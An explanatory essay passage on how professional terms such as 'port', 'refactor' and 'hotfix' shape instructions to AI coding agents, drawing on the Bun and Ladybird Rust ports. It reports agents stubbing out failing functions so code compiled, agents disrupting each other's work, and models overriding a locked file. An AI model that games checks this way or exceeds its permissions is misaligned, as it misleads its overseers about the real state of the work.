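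Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude at work at the busiest times. (Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.) The plan was a "mechanical port" that changed as little behaviour as possible. Sumner and the agents added a great deal to that phrase:

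- Three hours of discussion with Claude produced a porting guide. It runs to about 600 lines, according to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and bans Rust's standard tools for files and networks because Bun has its own.
- A second file recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Zig leaves this to the programmer, but Rust needs to know it.
- Bun's existing tests, with more than a million checks, could run on both versions because their authors had written them in a third language.
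- Two separate Claude sessions reviewed each piece of new code and looked for reasons to reject it.
- After agents disrupted each other's work with version-control commands, Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands.

The agents still misread an instruction. When Sumner asked them to get all the "crates" (units of Rust code) to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but it was useless as a port because those functions did nothing. The agents had been working on a port all along, but they evidently didn't apply that wider purpose to a narrower instruction given later. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

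The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. For example, one kind of safety check always runs in Zig, but the similar check in Rust is left out of the finished program. In one place, the check contained a step that added a file to a list, so that step was left out too. No definition of "port" would have prevented this, because the agent was trying to preserve the behaviour but lacked the skill.

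Bun's port also raised the question of what counts as behaviour. One test fed the program 25,000 nested tables and expected an error. The Rust version failed the test because it used less memory for this kind of work and could read the tables. A strictly faithful port would also have kept the crashes and memory leaks, which Sumner wanted gone because they were the reason for leaving Zig.

The project behind Ladybird, a new web browser, took a stricter approach with a smaller piece of software. It ported part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust and required from the start that the old and new versions produce byte-for-byte identical output. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) reports that the port took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts to Claude Code and Codex, and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust.

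Few engineers would take "port" to require identical output. The output here is internal code that the browser's users never see, and a port that generated slightly different code with the same effect would normally be fine. Meeting the requirement made the Rust clumsier, because it had to imitate details of the old C++ design, and Kling has postponed cleaning it up. But the requirement also made checking simple. Kling browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared everything they produced. Asking for more than the term requires can be worthwhile if the stricter condition is easier to test.

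Kling reports no regressions in more than 65,000 tests, but this doesn't show that the stricter requirement worked better than Bun's approach. Bun had 19 known regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust. At that rate, we would expect about 0.6 regressions in Ladybird's 25,000 lines, with a slightly better than even chance of none. Bun's regressions also had time to surface after the merge, whereas Kling was writing soon after the work finished.

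Neither project tried the port without the additions, so nobody can measure how much the word contributed. Part of its contribution is clear from the list of things the projects didn't have to write.

| What the agents needed to know | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| What the new program should do | The old program, which "port" makes the standard |
| How exact the match should be | A separate decision: minimal changes for Bun, identical output for Ladybird |
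| Whether to keep the old design | A separate decision |
| Which features of Rust to use | Bun's guide, and Kling's prompts |
| How to check the result | Tests and side-by-side comparison |

The old program supplied by far the most detail. Nobody had to describe what its 535,496 lines of code did, because the agents could read and run them. "Refactor" also gets much of its meaning from existing code. With "titrate", someone has to write down the right maximum dose, because a patient's chart doesn't contain it. A term therefore saves the most writing when its limits refer to something the agent can inspect.

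A port can keep the old design or change it. Anthropic's guide to large migrations describes another project, in which Mike Krieger moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript and redesigned it in the process. Krieger counted any change in behaviour as a bug and compared the two versions in seven realistic scenarios. Someone who says only "port it" hasn't said which of these kinds of project they want.

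In Anthropic's account of the Bun port, one agent translated three files according to the guide, and another translated three "like a senior Rust engineer". A third agent compared the results and used the differences to write new rules. This exposed two problems that would otherwise have spread across all 1,448 files. The phrase was too vague to control the whole port, but it helped reveal gaps in the written rules.

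### Terms designed for citation

Most terms of art grew out of usage, but some have official definitions that people can cite. The International Chamber of Commerce first published its Incoterms, a set of three-letter terms for the sale of goods, in 1936. The eleven terms in the 2020 edition determine who pays for transport and who bears the risk of loss or damage in transit.

Suppose a seller in Shanghai ships timber to Rotterdam and a storm ruins it at sea.

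| Term in the contract | Who bears the loss |
| --- | --- |
| FOB Shanghai (free on board) | The buyer, because the risk passed once the timber was on the ship |
| CIF Rotterdam (cost, insurance and freight) | The buyer, but the seller had to arrange insurance that the buyer can claim on |
| DAP Rotterdam (delivered at place) | The seller, because the timber never arrived |

Traders should name the edition as well, as in "FOB Shanghai, Incoterms 2020". In editions before 2010, the risk under FOB passed when the goods crossed the ship's rail, but it now passes when they are on board. The citation also prevents confusion with the American Uniform Commercial Code, where "F.O.B." followed by the buyer's city makes the seller responsible for the whole journey. Incoterms don't settle when ownership passes.

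Even a term with a written definition can need clarifying once people start using it, as has happened in software. In 1997, Scott Bradner wrote RFC 2119 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, to define the words those standards use for requirements. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, and "MAY" marks something optional. "SHOULD" allows exceptions, but only after someone has understood and weighed the consequences. Readers then disagreed about whether a lower-case "must" counted, so a 2017 update, RFC 8174, limited the special meanings to words in capitals.

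Semantic Versioning, a scheme for numbering software releases, would be useful in instructions to agents because it defines a "patch" release as one that contains only backward-compatible bug fixes. The instruction "Prepare a patch release under Semantic Versioning 2.0.0" therefore rules out new features and gives the agent a specification to consult if it is unsure.

A team could do the same for its own verbs. It might write once that "refactor" forbids any change to return values, errors or stored data but allows changes to timing and log messages. Later instructions on that project could then just say "refactor", and people would no longer need to argue about whether log messages may change. There doesn't seem to be any research on whether agents follow a cited definition more reliably than an uncited one.

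### Whether project instruction files help

Such definitions fit naturally in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read along with the user's request. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules in each session. One of its examples, from a Python library for biologists, has just 21 lines.

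*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that context files didn't significantly improve agents' performance on coding tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on three Python projects and also found no improvement in correctness, though it could have missed a benefit smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

Both studies mainly measured whether agents solved the task, and a file that lists limits isn't meant to help with that. In AM-Bench, too, completion rates didn't indicate whether agents respected the constraints.

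There is better evidence that the files affect how agents work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* reports that agents followed the instructions well, and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, one way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite. In Lim and Neo's locked-file experiment, a rule in the project's instructions stopped two of three models from overriding the lock.

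The files can also do harm when they go out of date, as when Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an old instruction. O'Reilly's article recommends deleting anything the code already makes clear and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons and safety limits. A definition of "refactor" would be among the things to keep.

A team also needs to check that its harness loads the file, because *Harness Engineering* found that harnesses do this in different ways. Some load an instruction file from a subfolder only when the agent opens something in that folder, so an agent could plan a hotfix before it sees the local definition of "hotfix". Others stop at the first suitable file they find, so an agent in a project with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md may see only one. Hermes blocks an entire file if any of its text resembles an attempt to hijack the agent.

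### Objections and replies

Critics of relying on professional terms can point to several weaknesses.

| Objection | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Lay users speak loosely, and may type "refactor" when they mean "make it better". | The strict reading is usually cheap to correct, because the user can ask for more. |
| Experts disagree. Nearly half of the Microsoft engineers who defined refactoring left out preserving behaviour. | Most of them still saw new bugs as a risk. An agent can rely on the limits that nearly everyone accepts and ask about the others. |
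| Usage drifts. "Hotfix" probably began as a repair to a running system and now often means any urgent one. | A project can cite a dated definition, as traders do with Incoterms. |
| Meanings differ by field. A hospital keeps the entry it amends, and a programmer replaces it. | The task usually reveals the field, and courts' tests for technical meaning help when it doesn't. |
| A term may license too much. "Hotfix" lets engineers cut back on testing. | An agent can demand more evidence before it treats a word as a permission than before it treats it as a limit. |

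The reply about lay users has an exception, because the professional meaning of a term isn't always the cautious one. Someone new to Git who asks an agent to "amend" yesterday's work may not expect to lose the old version. For such words, the agent should choose the reading that is easier to undo, whether or not it is the expert one.

Agents may also make the drift worse. They now write a large share of new code and its descriptions. If they label mixed changes as refactoring, as they sometimes do, later models will train on those labels and may learn a looser meaning. Human programmers have always had the same effect on programming terms, but agents produce far more text. Citing a definition protects a project from this drift but doesn't stop it elsewhere.

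The last objection is probably the most serious because a wrong permission can do more damage than a wrong limit. Suppose a manager asks an agent to "audit" the payroll. Auditors examine confidential records, so the word could seem to authorise opening every employee's medical claims. But a human auditor has that access under an engagement letter and is bound by a professional duty of secrecy, while the agent has only the word "audit" to go on. It should treat the audit as read-only and ask before opening the claims.

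The drawback of this rule is that an engineer who types "hotfix" in an emergency wants the agent to move fast, and would be annoyed if it insisted on the full release process. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance which steps a hotfix may skip and who can call for one, much as GitLab does with exceptions to its freezes.

### Asking, or stating a reading

An agent that isn't sure what a term permits can state how it understands the request and carry on, instead of guessing or stopping to ask. For the billing module, it might write, "I'm treating this as a strict refactoring, so invoices will still round down. That rounding may be a bug, and I'll list it separately."

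The statement is worth making if it saves more time than it takes to read. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has misunderstood, the user would catch half of such mistakes from the statement, and redoing the work would take 30 minutes. The statement then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, and the user needs only a few seconds to read it. These figures are again invented, but the statement is so quick to read that it should nearly always be worth making when the user is present and the work is easy to undo. The agent has to make it before starting the work, because in a final summary it can only help the user find mistakes already made.

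Asking is better than guessing when a mistake would be hard to undo, and also when the possible readings lead to very different work. "Port it to TypeScript" could mean keeping the old design or replacing it, and an agent that guesses wrong might waste a weekend's computing. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec adds that a model should cover all the possible readings of an ambiguous question if it can. An agent can do this for a contract by supplying a reference copy with the amendment, but it can't both hold and cancel a patient's warfarin.

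A good clarifying question names the specific limit in doubt. For example, anyone who knows the business can answer "Should invoices keep rounding down?" with one word. If the agent instead asks "What do you mean by refactor?", the user has to give the explanation that the term was supposed to save them, and a user who learned the word last week may not have one.
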